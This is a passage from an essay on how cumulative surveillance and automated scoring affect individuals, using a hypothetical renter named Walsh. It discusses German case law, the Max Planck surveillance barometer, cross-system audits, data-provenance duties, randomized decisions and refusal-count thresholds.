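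German constitutional law recognises *cumulative interference* (additiver Grundrechtseingriff), in which several measures together violate a person's rights even if each is lawful alone. The Federal Constitutional Court considered this in a 2005 case where police had tracked a terrorism suspect with a GPS device while also watching him in other ways. It upheld the surveillance but required the prosecutor in charge to know about every measure under way against the suspect and to document them all in the case file. This makes one official responsible for the combined effect, a role that nobody has in Walsh's case.

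In 2010 the same court struck down a law that made telecoms companies store everyone's connection data. It added that the state must not record everything citizens do with their freedom, and that lawmakers must consider existing data stores before creating another. But the court objected to the law's weak safeguards, not to the overall level of surveillance. No German court appears to have struck down a law solely because the total amount of surveillance was too high.

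### An attempt to calculate the total

The legal scholar Alexander Roßnagel responded to the 2010 ruling by proposing a total account of state surveillance, the *Überwachungsgesamtrechnung*. In Austria, epicenter.works (2020) updated its handbook for such an account, arguing that the public can judge whether surveillance has become intolerable only by looking at all the measures together.

The German government commissioned the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law to attempt such an assessment. The researchers listed 3,228 legal powers, according to heise online's *Monitoring*. *How to Design a Surveillance Barometer Model* explains how they rated the powers on weighted criteria, each with a scale from 1 to 10. Nine criteria cover how intrusive a power is, including how private the data are and how long the measure may last. Another nine cover safeguards, such as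 independent control.

The institute also wanted to count how often authorities use each power, because a rarely used measure affects few people, however intrusive it is. Secret searches of computers are extremely rare, for example, while the monitoring of financial data affects almost everybody. But the intelligence services refused to supply figures, and many police forces do not record which legal power an officer relied on. In Saarland, however, police have had to state this in their applications since 2021.

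According to the Max Planck Society's *What is the current state of Germany's security laws?* (2025), the study rated most surveillance powers as moderately severe but could not determine whether Germany has too much surveillance. This partly confirms Pohle's warning in *Freiheitsbestandsanalyse statt ÜGR* (2019) that the idea of a total account promises more than it can deliver. The institute put an interactive version online in May 2026 (announced in *A Tool for Democratic Transparency*), so the public can at least compare states and areas of life.

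The institute's researchers have also begun to consider how an account could cover data that companies collect. A 2025 book chapter listed on the institute's project page, *Periodic Surveillance Barometer for Germany*, addresses this subject. For private scoring, such an account could show how many kinds of company may read a credit file and how often they do. It would describe the burden on renters in general but would not identify Walsh's case.

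### Following the same people across systems

Toups and colleagues propose auditing together all the systems that judge a person. They build a table with one row per person and one column per decision-maker, and mark each failure with a 1. A row of 1s means that every system failed that person. For renters, a 1 would usually have to mean a refusal rather than a mistake, because nobody knows whether a refused applicant would have paid the rent.

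To fill in Walsh's row, an auditor would need outcomes from landlords, insurers, banks, shops and platforms, linked by a code instead of her name. Critics of de facto scoring fear exactly this kind of joined file. The Dutch system SyRI also used codes, but it then restored the names of the people it flagged.

An audit can avoid that last step because it needs only counts. It also needs data on far fewer people than a fraud-detection system does. In the earlier example, where five companies read one flawed file, all five would refuse about 33 of 10,000 honest applicants. If their errors were independent, almost no one would be refused by all five. Real people apply to different companies, so researchers would need a larger sample or companies willing to run test applicants through their models, as the hiring vendor pymetrics did.

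The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to give vetted researchers access to data for studying risks to society. A similar rule for credit bureaus and screening companies could let researchers link each person's records on a secure computer, take away only totals and delete the linking codes afterwards. Volunteers could also request their own records and donate them, though people who already suspect a problem would be more likely to take part.

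Removing names does not fully protect the people in the sample. If three particular landlords refused a renter in May and a platform suspended her in July, she may be the only person with that pattern, which could identify her. Stronger privacy protections also limit how much an audit can help any one person. Researchers could report how many people are in Walsh's position and whether one bureau's file explains it, but they could not help her find a flat without knowing who she is.

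### Recording where a flag came from and went

A *provenance* duty would require companies to record where a score or flag came from, what evidence it rests on and who received it. EU law contains parts of this duty. A company must tell a person who asks whatever it knows about the source of her data, but it has little to tell her if it kept no record. When it corrects data, it must inform each recipient unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The Commission expects a company under investigation for social scoring to show where its data came from. In the United States, a credit file must show who obtained it during the past year, or during the past two years for employers.

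Because people in the EU must ask each company separately who received their data, Walsh would need seven requests to trace the desk to everyone who relied on it. Companies normally have a month to reply:

| Month | Whom Walsh asks | Whom the replies should name |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Furniture shop | Fraud scorer, debt collector |
| 2 | Fraud scorer, debt collector | Second shop, short-stay platform, credit bureau |
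| 3 | Credit bureau | Three screening companies, car insurer |
| 4 | Three screening companies | Three landlords |

If she started in mid-May, she would finish in mid-September, two months after the platform suspended her. If each company had to pass her request along the chain, she could get the whole list with one request to any of them.

Provenance would also keep a landlord from counting one record as several warnings. He would see that Walsh's credit score and tenant score had both dropped because of the debt, and that the debt was based on a courier's record that her bank had not accepted. He would not need access to her other purchases.

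A complete list of recipients would reveal where Walsh shops, insures her car and looks for a home. Each company could therefore keep only its own link in the chain, and Walsh's phone could assemble the companies' answers, so no central office would hold the whole chain. A landlord might still demand to see her list. British law already makes it an offence to force people to request and hand over certain records about themselves, such as criminal records, as a condition of a job or service. A similar rule could protect the list.

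Fraud companies have a more serious objection, which is that a thief who learns which shops have flagged a stolen card knows which ones to avoid. The law could allow a short delay before disclosure, or require the company to disclose the accusation and its recipients but not the signals its software uses. Walsh needs to learn that the shop accused her of lying about a delivery, and a real thief would learn little from that.

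### Variety and chance

Another approach is to stop decision-makers from agreeing so closely. Hedden and Raghavan report that Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman have proposed making it illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate hiring or lending. Such a ban would not help Walsh, whose landlords already used three screening companies that all had the same false debt in their files.

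*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) argues for adding chance to some decisions and reports experiments in which this reduced systemic exclusion. Unlike an audit, randomizing does not require joining a person's records from different decision-makers. A landlord needs only his own score for the applicant, a random number, and a log that lets an inspector check that the draw was honest.

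Suppose each landlord accepts everyone who scores 60 or more, refuses everyone who scores 40 or less, and gives people in between a chance that rises evenly with the score. Walsh's score of 44 would give her a 20% chance. If she scored 44 with all three landlords, her chance of at least one offer would be about 49% (1 − 0.8³), compared with zero under a fixed cut-off of 50. Someone who scored 56 with all three, and would have been accepted by all of them under the cut-off, would have a 0.8% chance of three refusals. Each landlord must make a separate random draw, because a single shared draw would leave Walsh with only a 20% chance overall.

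Random draws make tenant selection less accurate. If 8% of tenants who score 44 fall behind on rent, compared with 5% of those who score 56, giving 100 flats to the first group instead of the second leads to three more cases of arrears. When flats are scarce, any flat Walsh gains is one that somebody else loses. Applicants who can afford ten application fees also get ten draws.

Supporters of lotteries rely partly on the philosopher John Broome, who holds that people with equal claims to something scarce should have equal chances of getting it, and people with slightly weaker claims should have slightly smaller chances. Hedden and Raghavan accept that the first claim is plausible but see little argument for the second. They add that even if Broome is right, a lottery can be less fair than a fixed rule. If one applicant deserves a 90% chance and another 10%, giving the flat to the first outright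 comes closer to those chances than tossing a coin.

Their objection is weaker where scores are too imprecise to distinguish between people. If a difference of 12 points is mostly noise, a lottery gives up little accuracy and stops the same noise from deciding every application. A lottery would make less sense for choosing between someone with a steady income and someone who clearly cannot pay. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* warns against using lotteries in criminal justice, where they could wrong the people subject to the decision. A lottery also would not correct Walsh's false debt, and a landlord who had to explain a rejection to her might have to write that she lost the draw.

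### How much is too much?

Judging the total requires a threshold beyond which it is excessive, and nobody has a clear one. In the 2010 ruling on connection data, the majority called the storage a particularly serious interference with people's rights, while one dissenting judge called it minor. Forum Privatheit, a German research group on privacy, considers a fixed upper limit on surveillance neither possible nor sensible. Private refusals are even harder to assess together, because being refused a flat three times may be normal in a city with few flats and alarming in one with many.

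A legislature could require a check after a set number of refusals instead of limiting the total. After a third refusal based on the same record, for example, the credit bureau would have to verify that record with evidence from both sides. Landlords and insurers would have to report such refusals to the bureau, which today sees who reads a file but not what they decide. The third landlord's refusal would have triggered the check before Walsh's insurer raised her premium, and the bank's letter could have resolved the matter.

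The rule would not cover the fraud mark that led to her suspension, because the bureau never sees that mark. The rule would also give the bureau a count of each person's refusals, which lenders would want to buy, so the law would have to forbid any other use of the count. A threshold of two refusals would catch errors sooner but require more checks, and the right threshold would depend on how many disputed records turn out to be false.
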